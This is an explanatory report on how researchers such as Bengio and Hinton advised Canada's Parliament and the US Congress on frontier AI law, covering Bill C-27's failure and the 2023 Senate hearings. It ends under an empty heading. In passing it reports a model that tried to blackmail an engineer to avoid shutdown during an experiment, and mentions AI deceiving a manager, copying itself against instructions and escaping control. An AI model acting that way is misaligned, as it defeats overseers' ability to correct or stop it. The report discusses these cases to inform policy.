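# How scientists advise Canadian and US legislators on frontier AI regulation

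## How scientific advice reaches Parliament and Congress

Since 2022, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have advised the Canadian Parliament and the US Congress on how to regulate the most capable AI systems. They have testified before committees, sat on government councils, written reports that governments commissioned, briefed legislators in private and signed open letters. Some want developers to demonstrate that a system is safe before releasing it, while others think any law written now will rest on guesses. Legislators, few of whom have scientific training, have had to choose between these views. The effect of the advice depends partly on its quality and partly on the route it takes, which differs between Ottawa and Washington.

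Two scientists based in Canada appear in most of the cases. Yoshua Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of the AI institute Mila. In February 2024 he told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that he was the most cited computer scientist in the world. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned to review the evidence, and in 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that tries to design AI systems that are safe from the start. Geoffrey Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, worked on neural networks when few funders would support them, and in 2004 he proposed a research programme on them to the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his early work.

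### Frontier AI and the limits of testing

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software and answer a question about chemistry, whereas older AI systems mostly did one job each. A model at the frontier this year may be ordinary next year, which makes the term hard to define in a statute.

Developers train a frontier AI model rather than writing its behaviour line by line, as programmers write accounting software. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a neural network, a mathematical structure that loosely imitates brain cells, until the network predicts text well. Further rounds reward it for answers that people or other models rate highly. Researchers can so far explain only parts of how the resulting network works. A structural engineer can calculate the load at which a beam will fail, but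 AI developers have no comparable way to calculate the conditions under which a model will lie to its user or help someone build a weapon.

Bengio testified before Canada's House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology in March 2026 (*Evidence*, 2026). He attributed the failures of current systems to misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals other than those its developers or users intend. His example was a model that tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid shutdown during an experiment. The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use. Bengio also counted criminal misuse as misalignment, though many researchers separate the two because a model that obeys a criminal is doing what its user wants. He said that companies "cannot mathematically guarantee" that their systems will behave as intended.

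Scientists cannot guarantee that a model is safe, but they can evaluate it by testing what it can do or how it behaves. The developer or an outside body may run these evaluations. Testers might ask a model to break into a practice computer network, or give it a simulated office job and watch whether it deceives its manager. A bad result is good evidence of danger, but a clean result is weaker evidence of safety, because testers can only try the situations they have thought of, and the model will be used in others after release. A bill that requires models to be safe therefore cannot name a test that would prove they are.

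### How a bill becomes law in Canada

In Canada, most federal laws start inside the government. Once officials decide that a policy needs legislation, the minister may let them consult provinces, outside experts and other interested parties before drafting begins. Barnes (2025) describes the next steps in *The Legislative Process*, a Library of Parliament guide. The department writes a Memorandum to Cabinet, which asks for policy approval and contains drafting instructions. If Cabinet agrees, Department of Justice lawyers write the bill in English and French, and a minister introduces it, usually in the House of Commons. Cabinet has already decided the law's purpose by the time most outside scientists can read the bill.

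The bill then needs three readings in each chamber. The first involves no debate, and the second is a debate and vote on the bill's principle. A committee then hears witnesses and votes on the text clause by clause. This order limits what scientific witnesses can change. After second reading, committee members can propose only amendments that fit the principle and scope the House has approved, as the House of Commons' *Legislative Process* explains. A witness can persuade them to tighten a definition or add a category, but it is too late to make the bill regulate something else, unless a minister chose to send it to committee before second reading.

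Members of Parliament (MPs) outside Cabinet can introduce bills, but a bill that spends public money needs a royal recommendation, which only the government can obtain. An MP could therefore hardly create a new AI regulator against the government's wishes. Even after Parliament passes a bill, some Acts come into force only when Cabinet orders it, and officials may write much of the detail later in regulations. At the committee's February 2024 meeting, one MP was reluctant to pass an imperfect AI bill because, by that member's estimate, Parliament takes five to ten years to revisit a law.

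### How a bill becomes law in the United States

Only members of Congress can introduce a bill, but any of the 435 representatives and 100 senators may do so. Their staff draft the text, typically with help from nonpartisan attorneys in each chamber's Office of the Legislative Counsel. A scientist who wants a clause in a bill needs one willing office and does not have to wait for the executive branch to take up the subject.

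Congressional committees receive far more bills than they can examine, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). The chair decides which ones get a hearing or a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Most of the others advance no further and lapse when the two-year Congress ends. LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature*, a running tally, lists 19,315 measures introduced in the Congress of 2023 and 2024 and 275 completed, about one in seventy. For the current Congress, it lists 140 completed so far out of 19,835. TribLive reported in March 2026 that this Congress was on pace to enact fewer measures than any in at least half a century.

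A bill that survives committee still has to pass both chambers in identical form. In the Senate that usually takes 60 of 100 votes to end debate, and the president may then veto the bill. But a US committee can replace a bill's entire text at markup, so late advice can change more than it could in Ottawa, if the chair wants it to. A bill can also advance without any hearing. Advisers therefore most need to convince the committee chairs. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026) and will take over as chairs in January.

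### Testimony and written briefs

Testimony is the most visible channel for scientific advice and one of the narrowest. In the Commons, MPs give the committee clerk lists of suggested witnesses, and the committee chooses among them according to the type of study and the time available. At the March 2026 hearing, three witnesses shared an hour. Each had up to five minutes for an opening statement, and the first MP then had six minutes for questions. He asked two witnesses about job losses, the arrival of human-level AI, what Parliament should do at once, and the government's record on consultation. Bengio answered the question about what Parliament should do in about a minute or less, recommending legislation that Canada would coordinate with like-minded countries.

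American hearings follow a similar pattern, with short oral remarks, a longer written statement and turns of questions that often last five minutes. Five minutes of speech is perhaps 700 words, while the average transcript in *CoCoHD*, a collection of hearings from 1997 to 2024, has more than 33,000 words (Hiray, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

Members do not always ask questions to learn something. Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar (2025), in *C-QUERI*, assembled transcripts of 16,130 congressional hearings and describe many of the questions as rhetorical, adversarial or staged for an audience. They also trained software to guess a member's party from the wording of a question. It was right 59 per cent of the time, eight percentage points better than always guessing the more common party, with results above 70 per cent in some committees and close to chance in others. This modest result is compatible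 with hearings in which members of both parties want to know the answer. Official transcripts of congressional hearings appear between two months and two years after the hearing, too late for much of the drafting of legislation, while the House of Commons usually publishes its own within 14 days.

According to the Canadian House of Commons guide for witnesses, parliamentary privilege protects witnesses from prosecution and civil suits over what they tell a committee, but not if they repeat it in public elsewhere. Committees can also hear witnesses in private. Both provisions could matter to a researcher with inside knowledge of a company.

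Written briefs give more room, and anyone may submit one. The House of Commons sets a general limit of 10 pages. A longer brief must include a summary of no more than 500 words, which may be the only part that the committee translates and distributes. Members receive only material that is in both official languages, so witnesses have to send briefs at least five working days ahead. The guide asks for specific recommendations, especially proposed amendments to bills. This is easier for a lawyer who can draft a replacement clause than for a scientist whose main message is that nobody yet knows how to measure the risk.

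### Councils, commissioned reports and private briefings

Standing advisory councils meet for months or years, so their members can explain a difficult point more than once. These councils mostly advise the executive. Bengio was co-chairing the Canadian government's advisory committee on AI when he testified in 2024, and American presidents have had a Council of Advisors on Science and Technology since 1990. Cabinet controls most bills in Canada, so scientists on such a council are close to the drafting. Their American counterparts have influence over the administration, but Congress may ignore their advice.

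Governments and legislatures also commission reports. The oldest such arrangement in the United States dates from 1863, when Congress chartered the National Academy of Sciences to investigate any scientific subject at a government department's request. A commissioned report can set out the evidence and record where experts disagree in more detail than a five-minute statement can. Reports are slow, though, because a panel has to recruit its members, gather evidence and agree on a text. The models it set out to study may be obsolete by the time it publishes.

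Much of the remaining advice is given in private. Committee members and staff supplement hearings with informal briefings, where the companies have a large advantage. In Transformer's 2026 article *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says congressional staff come to him because their boss wants to do something on AI and has given them no other direction. Transformer argues that company-sponsored briefings fill the gap when staff lack the knowledge to question what they hear. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on lobbying, Google $16.5 million and Meta $26 million, although Google's and Meta's totals cover much besides AI. Private briefings have no public transcripts, so outsiders can rarely tell which adviser a clause came from.

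### Open letters, fellows and safety institutes

Scientists don't need an invitation to publish an open letter. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including Bengio and Hinton, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A statement that short can attract signatures from people who would disagree about any particular law, but it gives drafters no text to copy into a bill. Public warnings do influence the legislative agenda. The New Republic's *It’s Time to Bring Back Congress’s Nerd Squad* reported in October 2026 that a series of warnings from senior researchers and executives at AI companies had shaken Washington.

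Fellowships place advisers in legislators' offices. TechCongress places technologists with individual members of Congress, and the Horizon Fellowship places people with technology expertise in Congress and federal agencies. The Foundation for American Innovation trains staff who already work there. A fellow can explain an evaluation to a legislator on the afternoon of a vote, which is harder for an outside professor. Critics object that some of these programmes have links to the technology industry. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, who broadly supports them, asked, in comments to Transformer, why Congress relies on private money for expertise it could hire itself.

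AI safety institutes, the newest channel, are government bodies that study and test advanced AI, usually without power to regulate it. Canada has had one since 2024. The American institute opened in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and in June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reported in January 2026 that Representative Jay Obernolte wanted to write the centre into law so that each new administration would not start again with a new agency. The spending package that the Senate passed that month allowed it up to $10 million, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Developers do not have to cooperate. An executive order of June 2026 asked them to submit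 models for federal review before release. This request went further than any earlier federal intervention in the industry but was formally voluntary, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

### Legislators' own scientific staff

Legislators also have research staff they can ask. In Ottawa, the Library of Parliament provides impartial research to members of both chambers and to committees. A committee's analyst is its subject expert and can answer questions about the direction of a study. In Washington, the Congressional Research Service acts as shared staff for all members, providing public reports, confidential memoranda and briefings from the first idea for a bill to oversight of the law. The service is short of AI specialists. Its director told a House committee in June 2026 that $1.6 million would help it hire some and obtain a specialised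 AI model, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026). The service had tried using AI to summarise bills, but fewer than 3 per cent of the summaries met its standards.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has a science and technology team that grew from 49 people in 2019 to a projected 175 in 2025, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025). The team writes long technology assessments, several of them on generative AI, and can comment on a draft bill in as little as 24 hours. In *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, Brown (2026) asked senators for more money but still expected GAO as a whole to employ 10.2 per cent fewer people than at the end of fiscal 2024.

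Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to advise it on science and technology. A board with equal numbers of legislators from each party approved the office's studies. The OTA produced about 750 reports and other papers before Congress stopped its funding in 1995, when, according to the physics organisation AIP, it had about 150 staff and a budget of $22 million. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* gives both sides of the argument over the office. Admirers found its reports balanced and authoritative, while critics said that some were biased, that the office duplicated work done elsewhere, and that it took too long for the pace of lawmaking. Slowness is a bigger problem for AI than it was for most of the subjects the office studied, but slow work can stay useful. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, The New Republic recounts,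 lawmakers at a hearing turned to an eight-year-old OTA report on weapons of mass destruction.

Congress never repealed the law that established the office, and members have tried several times to revive it. The latest attempt came on October 29, 2026, when Obernolte and four Democrats introduced a bill to reopen it as the Congressional Office of Technology. The new office would have to answer any member's request for technical help within 14 days, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office*. It could also take on scientists from universities and companies for up to a year, with safeguards against conflicts of interest. The bill specifies no funding and was introduced with about two months left on the congressional calendar, according to FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*. Supporters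 most recently sought $6 million. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that a modern equivalent of the old office would cost closer to $100 million a year.

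## Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, 2022 to 2025

François-Philippe Champagne, then Canada's innovation minister, introduced the country's first general bill on AI on 16 June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was Part 3 of Bill C-27. The other two parts would have rewritten the privacy rules for businesses and created a tribunal for privacy cases. Over the next two and a half years, computer scientists, law professors and advocates urged MPs to pass the Act, amend it, start again or drop the idea. The bill was still in committee when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

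Ryan Turnbull, a Liberal MP, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology in December 2023 that the bill had begun with recommendations from the minister's AI advisory committee, whose members he described as industry experts. Bengio co-chaired the advisory committee. Elissa Strome, who directs Canada's national AI strategy at the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, was a member and later told MPs that the advisory committee had discussed the bill.

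### A law that left its main term undefined

The Act would mainly have required companies that built or ran "high-impact" AI systems to identify the risks of harm and biased results, reduce them, and monitor whether the measures worked. According to Business Law Today's *Canada's First AI Act Proposed*, companies would also have had to notify the minister as soon as feasible if a system caused material harm or was likely to. The law firm Blakes noted that the Act would have made it an offence to use or supply a system likely to cause serious harm. A witness told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (2023) that fines for breaking the regulations could reach $10 million or 3 per cent of gross revenues.

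The bill did not make clear which systems it covered, because it defined a high-impact system as one that met criteria in regulations the government had not yet written. Elizabeth May, a Green MP, called this a tautology in the House of Commons in March 2023 and asked when members would know what the bill meant, according to openparliament.ca, a site that republishes parliamentary debates. The government drafted the bill this way because AI was changing quickly and Cabinet can replace a regulation without asking Parliament for a new Act. Witnesses expected the first regulations to take about two years.

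The bill defined harm more precisely, as physical or psychological injury, property damage or financial loss suffered by an individual. The minister was to enforce the bill's rules, supported by an AI and data commissioner in the same department. Because that department also promotes Canada's AI industry, critics feared regulatory capture, meaning regulation shaped to serve the companies it is meant to restrain. The bill exempted the defence minister and the heads of the two main intelligence agencies.

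### The amendments of November 2023

The House approved the bill in principle on 24 April 2023, in votes of 205 to 109 and 203 to 112. By the time the industry committee began its hearings that September, millions of people were using ChatGPT, and the original text did not mention systems of that kind. On 28 November Champagne sent the committee the text of his proposed amendments to the Act, with a guide by his department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023), explaining the reasons for each.

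The main change was a schedule of seven classes of high-impact use. The classes covered:

- employment decisions, such as hiring and promotion
- decisions about who receives a service, at what cost and in what order
- biometric identification, and guesses about a person's behaviour or state of mind
- the moderation and ranking of online content
- health care and emergency services
- decisions by courts and administrative bodies
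- police work

Cabinet could add, change or delete classes by regulation, after weighing effects on human rights and on society.

Companies would have had separate duties for general-purpose systems. Before first releasing one, a company would have had to assess the harm that any reasonably foreseeable use could cause, take steps to reduce it and test whether those steps worked. It would also have needed a plain-language description of the system's limits, features that let people oversee the system, and an outside assessor to check compliance. The company would have had to make "best efforts" to let the public recognise text, images and video as AI output. The department chose that weaker standard because watermarking, which hides a detectable signal in the output, was still unproven. It planned to tighten the rule through regulations as the technique improved.

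The amendments would have let the commissioner order audits, enter premises and test systems. The commissioner would still have been part of the department, and the minister would have kept the power to order a company to fix a problem. The amendments also made clear that the duties would begin only when a company put a system on the market or into commercial use. Research and development would have fallen outside the Act, as in the European Union's AI Act. The researchers who testified in early 2024 were commenting on both the original bill and a long set of changes that the committee had not yet voted on.

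### Requests for a stronger bill

On 5 February Bengio told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (2024) that he broadly supported the Act but that enforcement was about two years away. He wanted some provisions to apply as soon as Parliament passed it, above all a registry. Developers of systems beyond a certain level of capability would report their security measures and safety assessments to the government. A regulator would use the best practices in these reports to set conditions for future permits. Companies with billions to spend would then have to demonstrate safety at their own expense rather than the taxpayer's. He proposed using the computing threshold from the 2023 American executive order to decide who must register, and letting the regulator adjust that threshold later.

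Bengio also wanted the high-impact classes to include national security risks and societal threats. His examples were capabilities a system might have, such as helping criminals design weapons or cyber-attacks, manipulating people as well as a human could, or copying itself against its instructions. None of the seven classes covered these, because each described a use rather than what a system could do.

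Two witnesses had raised the same difficulty a week earlier, in testimony recorded in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #106 for Industry, Science and Technology*. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and economics at the University of Toronto, doubted that any list of uses would last, because general-purpose systems end up being used in every activity. She asked for a mandatory registry of large models and for coverage of systemic harms such as financial instability and election interference. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the non-profit AI Governance and Safety Canada, suggested adding capabilities to the schedule, because some capabilities are dangerous whatever the developer intends.

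Bengio's last request was that developers demonstrate safety before a system is fully trained. The government had just done the opposite by starting the duties at the point of sale. Tessari L'Allié thought this a mistake for the most advanced systems, because they could be stolen from a laboratory or cause an accident there. Bengio did not tell the committee what would count as demonstrating safety. Jean-Denis Garon, a Bloc Québécois MP, compared the idea with drug approval, and Bengio agreed, adding that bridges and trains work the same way. The comparison supports putting the burden of proof on the company, but it is less helpful on method, because no accepted test can yet establish that an AI model is safe. When Brad Vis, a Conservative MP, questioned whether regulation could stop anything, Bengio conceded that no known method can fully guarantee against harm but said it would be foolish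 not to try.

Rick Perkins, another Conservative, worried that the general-purpose category was too broad. A company in his riding was training AI to tell scallops from surf clams, and he did not think a law on dangerous systems should cover it. Bengio defended the category, saying that general-purpose systems could do the most damage if misused and that their effects were the hardest to predict. He added that stricter oversight of them would encourage companies to build specialised systems, which are safer and which most businesses want. The government's definition covered only systems designed, or designed to be adapted, for use in many fields, so it would exclude the shellfish system.

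### Harm to groups and an independent regulator

The three witnesses who appeared with Bengio were not machine learning researchers and focused on other weaknesses. Ignacio Cofone, who then held a research chair in AI law at McGill University, said that the definition of harm left out most of the harm AI causes. If a biased program screens job applicants, a rejected applicant can seldom prove that bias was the reason, although statistics may show that the program disadvantages a whole group. He also cited damage to democracy from targeted misinformation. The Act had a separate provision on biased output that would have covered some of these harms, but its definition of harm mentioned only individuals. The proposed amendments left that definition unchanged, as the marked-up copy in Deeth Williams Wall's *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (2023) shows. They added group effects only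 as a factor for Cabinet to weigh when it revised the schedule.

Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal, wanted a commissioner wholly independent of the industry department, with the power to impose penalties and recommend new regulations. She objected to one department both funding the industry and policing it. Bengio agreed that no single ministry should house the regulator, but said he did not know how to arrange it.

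Strome asked for speed, flexibility and investment. She argued that regulation would help innovation by giving companies stability, and that the government needed to hire people who understood the technology. She said Canada had fallen from 15th to 23rd in the world for AI infrastructure on one index, and that its academics had no access in Canada to the computing power needed to examine advanced models. A regulator would need such researchers to run independent tests. Bengio thought the government would take too long to build its own technical expertise and should work with non-governmental organisations that already had it.

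On 31 January Nicolas Papernot, a University of Toronto computer scientist who works on security and privacy, had told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (2024) that the bill neglected how developers choose their training data. Models trained on the output of older models deteriorate, he said, and groups already exposed to bias may suffer most. The amendments required measures on training data but left their content to regulations.

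Papernot also warned that a duty to explain AI decisions could backfire, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #107 for Industry, Science and Technology*. He said researchers could not trace how a model reaches a particular prediction, so a company might give a plausible explanation unrelated to what the model did, much as firms make false environmental claims. He proposed learning from aviation, which has thorough procedures for reporting faults. Andrew Clement, an emeritus professor in the same university's information faculty, said the comparison was limited because everyone knows when a plane crashes, while the failures of a large digital system are scattered among many people and hard to analyse. The amendments would have required companies to report serious incidents, but companies could report only the incidents that someone noticed.

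### Calls to start again

Clement, who began his career in AI and has studied its social effects since the 1970s, told the same hearing that the government should take the Act back and redraft it. His main complaint was that consultation had favoured business. Champagne had cited more than 300 meetings with academics, businesses and civil society, but Clement counted 223 on the minister's list, overwhelmingly with business. American technology giants had 36 of them and Canadian civil society organisations nine. An MP who examined the list had reached a slightly different count, with 216 meetings with business and 28 with academics. Clement believed no amendment could repair the resulting lack of democratic legitimacy.

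In case MPs went ahead anyway, he listed minimum changes, including separating the Act from the privacy bill, moving the commissioner out of the department, recognising collective harm, banning some systems and requiring a regular review of the law.

Ana Brandusescu, an AI governance researcher at McGill, had made a related argument on 7 December 2023. She compared the industry department with nuclear agencies that both promote and regulate their industry, and predicted that commercial interests would prevail. She wanted several departments to write a new bill covering the public sector as well as companies. She also wanted it to protect workers, including the people in countries such as Kenya who label data for AI developers under conditions that have damaged their mental health.

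Bianca Wylie of Digital Public, who works on the public governance of technology, went further and asked MPs to remove the Act from the bill. She rejected the assumption that "something is better than nothing". She argued that AI raises different problems in a hospital, a restaurant and a day care, and that the ministers who already oversee those sectors should deal with them. She did not want an AI commissioner. Ashley Casovan, who had led work on the federal government's own rules for automated decisions, replied that some systems cross sectors and that someone has to be accountable for the gaps. Casovan was among about 75 researchers who had signed an open letter in April 2023 urging Parliament to move forward with the Act.

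Wylie's approach works better for a program with one job in one industry than for a model with thousands of uses. A transport regulator can examine a self-driving car, but no ministry was responsible for checking whether a chatbot could help someone make a weapon.

Some in industry also argued for delay. Todd Bailey, a lawyer at the business-led AI organisation Scale AI, said that AI was mathematics that makes predictions from data and that fear was a poor guide to legislation. He complained that AI businesses had made up only 5 per cent of the committee's witnesses. Clement had counted the minister's meetings, so business could dominate those and still be scarce among the witnesses. Bailey also thought the seven classes were too broad, since the health care class could cover software that schedules operating rooms. Nicole Janssen, co-chief executive of the AI company AltaML, disagreed with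 him about delay and called the bill necessary and a solid step in the right direction.

### Was an imperfect law better than none?

Bengio argued for passing the bill because nobody could say how soon disruptive advances would arrive. He preferred an imperfect law, with regulations that officials could adapt, to no law or a long postponement. He did not think voluntary commitments could substitute for a law. The government had a voluntary code for advanced AI, but its terms were vague, and companies that ignored it would save money at the expense of those that complied.

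Perkins, who gave the main reply, disliked passing an imperfect bill on so important a subject, because legislation takes five to ten years to come back to Parliament. He also did not want to give the department "a blank cheque" to make policy without returning to MPs. He thought the Act should contain a few governing principles, as the Canada Health Act does.

Perkins's two objections conflict. If Parliament rarely reopens a law, that is a reason to leave the details to regulations, which Cabinet can update, but having elected members settle the details would require them to amend the law whenever the technology changes. Hadfield favoured leaving details to regulations. She told the committee that Champagne's amendments had already moved too much from regulations into the Act, which would give businesses clarity for a while but make the law less useful later. As an interim measure, she proposed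 safe harbours, which are time-limited guidelines that would protect companies from legal action if they followed them. She also proposed licensing private regulators that would compete to oversee AI companies.

Bengio's argument also had a weak point: it assumed that officials could repair the law after Parliament passed it, but several of the faults that witnesses had identified were in the Act itself. No regulation could have extended the definition of harm to groups, moved the commissioner out of the department or applied the duties before a system reached the market. By Perkins's estimate, a law passed in 2024 would have kept those faults until sometime between 2029 and 2034. Cabinet could have added a national security class to the schedule, but the schedule classified systems by intended use, and a legitimate company does not intend its chatbot to help build weapons. The general-purpose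 duties might have covered that case, since they extended to any foreseeable use.

The gain in speed was also smaller than it sounded. Because the regulations would take two years, a bill passed in the summer of 2024 would have had little effect before mid-2026, which is why Bengio asked for a registry that would start at once. His argument is strong for a bill that included the registry, but the government's bill did not, so the argument for passing it rests mostly on the value of having a legal framework and a commissioner in place while officials worked out the rules.

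Clement's mandatory review would have answered part of Perkins's complaint, because Parliament would have committed in advance to reopening the law. Brian Masse of the New Democratic Party raised the similar possibility of a permanent joint committee of the House and Senate on AI. Cofone, Régis and Strome liked the idea. Bengio said he was not enough of a legal scholar to answer. Masse was frustrated by advice he summed up as "Hurry up—wait", because experts kept telling MPs to act quickly and also to stay in step with countries that had not yet acted.

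Later events support Bengio on one point. Those who wanted Parliament to reject the bill hoped for a better one, but in March 2026 a Conservative MP on the same committee could still say that Canada really had no AI laws. It is much harder to judge whether the Act would have prevented any harm by then, because companies would barely have begun to comply.

### How the bill died

The Parliament of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022), the official record of Bill C-27, lists 34 committee meetings between 26 September 2023 and 26 September 2024. The committee had to study a privacy law and an AI law together, alongside its other business. In January 2024, members argued at the end of one meeting over whether to question the head of Rogers about cellphone prices, and had to suspend the meeting for more than two weeks. They argued about cellphone prices again on 5 February,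 as soon as Bengio and the other witnesses had left. Masse complained that the bill was "soaking everything up".

In September 2024 Bengio told a conference in Montreal that the Act would probably not pass. Hemmadi (2024), in *Yoshua Bengio says proposed federal AI law stalling is 'unfortunate'*, reported that Bengio blamed technology lobbies for turning governments, researchers and start-up founders against any regulation, and predicted that Canada would pass AI laws once the United States did. Lobbying may well have mattered, and much of it is not on the public record. In the hearings, though, some of the strongest demands to scrap the bill came from people such as Wylie and Clement, who thought it too friendly to the industry.

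The committee held its last meeting on the bill two weeks later. On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign, and the governor general prorogued Parliament at his request. Prorogation ended the session, and the bill lapsed because it had not passed. MPs never voted on the Act at report stage or third reading, and it never reached the Senate.

The committee had not reported the bill back to the House, so its official text was unchanged since June 2022 and included none of the witnesses' advice. Champagne's proposed amendments included some of what they wanted, chiefly duties on general-purpose systems and a stronger commissioner, but he had published them before most of the researchers named here testified. Neither the bill nor the amendments included Bengio's registry, his national security category or his demand for proof of safety before training ends.

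### Verdicts since

Witnesses still disagree about the Act. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology in March 2026 that it had always felt like a rushed response to pressure to do something about AI. He thought it largely mirrored the European approach, which had failed to win broad support and which even France had slowly backed away from. He advised against reviving the Act under another name and preferred a modern privacy law and a narrower transparency act. The government was rewriting the bill while the committee studied it, which fits his charge of haste. His comparison with Europe needs some qualification. Champagne justified several amendments as aligning the bill with European law, but Régis doubted in 2024 that the two systems would fit together, and Clement wanted the Act to be more European,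 with a full scale of risk levels.

Colin Bennett, an emeritus political scientist at the University of Victoria who has studied privacy policy for over 40 years, told the same hearing that he could hardly imagine Canada without one overarching AI statute. "We may call it AIDA or we may call it something else," he said. He wanted the statute to be more comprehensive than the old bill, with credible oversight and much wider consultation, and he thought the European law had the categories about right. Bengio, on the same panel, said he agreed with Bennett about the European law. Tessari L'Allié told MPs in 2026 that his group still broadly supported what had been in Bill C-27, according to openparliament.ca, and that matching Europe should be the minimum.

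## The US Senate hearings and forums of 2023 and 2024

Three weeks after the House of Commons approved Bill C-27 in principle, a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee began its own study of AI. There was no government bill for witnesses to criticise, and the subcommittee's Democratic chair, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, wanted scientists and executives to help them write one. They held six hearings titled "Oversight of AI" between May 2023 and September 2024. In the autumn of 2023, the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, also ran a series of closed meetings for senators.

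### May 2023: OpenAI asks for a licensing agency

Blumenthal opened the first hearing, on 16 May, by playing a recording of remarks written by ChatGPT and spoken in an imitation of his voice that software had made from his speeches. Hendrix's (2023) transcript lists three witnesses: Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of the large AI companies.

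Altman proposed an agency that would license the development of the most capable models and could revoke those licences. Marcus also wanted an agency, with a safety review before a model reached the public. Montgomery disagreed with both and asked for "precision regulation", according to PBS's *Watch live*. She meant rules for particular uses of AI and none for the technology itself. The Canadian government was then taking much the same approach to regulating high-impact systems, and Gillian Hadfield's later objection to the Canadian list of uses applies equally to IBM's proposal. Four senators at the hearing, including the Republican Lindsey Graham, supported an AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

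Outside groups could add documents to the hearing record. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2023), includes a submission of more than 1,200 pages from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a non-profit.

### July 2023: Amodei, Bengio and Russell

The second hearing, on 25 July, took place four days after the White House announced voluntary safety commitments by seven AI companies. The witnesses were Bengio; Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who had worked on AI for over 40 years; and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, who had led research at OpenAI. All three were AI researchers who had signed that spring's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Their written statements are far more detailed than their opening remarks.

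Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, grouped AI risks by when they might arise. Bias, privacy and misinformation were already problems. Within two to three years, AI might help people misuse biology, chemistry, nuclear technology or computer networks, and later, autonomous systems might escape control. He asked senators to concentrate on the two-to-three-year risks, above all biology. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts testing whether AI models could explain the steps in making a biological weapon that textbooks and search engines don't cover. The models explained some of these steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from current progress, Amodei saw a substantial risk that future models would fill in all the missing steps.

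He extrapolated from three trends. The number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and training algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient every year. Multiplied together, these rates imply roughly six- to twentyfold annual growth in what goes into training, but he gave no formula for converting that growth into skill at biology. He also withheld the details of the weapons study and offered senators a private briefing. His caution was reasonable, but it prevented outside scientists from checking the main evidence for his warning.

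Amodei asked the government to secure the AI supply chain, from chip-making machines to the finished models on companies' servers. He also wanted every new model to pass safety tests during training and again before release, and he asked for public money for the science of testing, with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) overseeing the process. He warned, unusually for a chief executive speaking to a legislature about his own industry, that strict standards might cause a substantial slowdown in AI development, which "may be a necessary outcome". He admitted that the science of testing was in its infancy and said that rules without good measurement would be "a rubber stamp".

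Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, named four factors that governments could influence: who has access to powerful AI, whether it is aligned with human intentions, how capable it is, and how much it can do in the world. His measures followed from these:

- licences for companies and people with access to highly capable systems
- independent audits, with safety documentation before training, before release and afterwards
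- registration of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power
- limits on what capable systems can do online

He also proposed an international treaty, a UN agency to support it, and a network of non-profit laboratories in several countries to develop defences against rogue AI. Some of his suggestions had little chance in Congress, such as requiring people to register in person with identification before opening a social media account.

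Bengio wanted strict requirements or bans on advanced systems that might develop their own goals, and cited reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, as an example. Russell explained in his statement that OpenAI had used a form of reinforcement learning to stop ChatGPT from giving racist answers or helping people make biological weapons. A broadly worded ban on reinforcement learning could therefore have stopped developers from using one of their main safety methods.

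Bengio thought officials should be able to correct such mistakes quickly. He recommended Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act to the senators as a model because it left the details to regulations. MPs in Ottawa were soon attacking the act for the same reason. He argued that Congress needed an agency because nobody could know which rules would be necessary in one, two or three years. He also said that, by his calculations, good regulation might make a rogue AI 100 times less likely to appear, but he did not explain the calculation.

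### Russell's list of unacceptable behaviours

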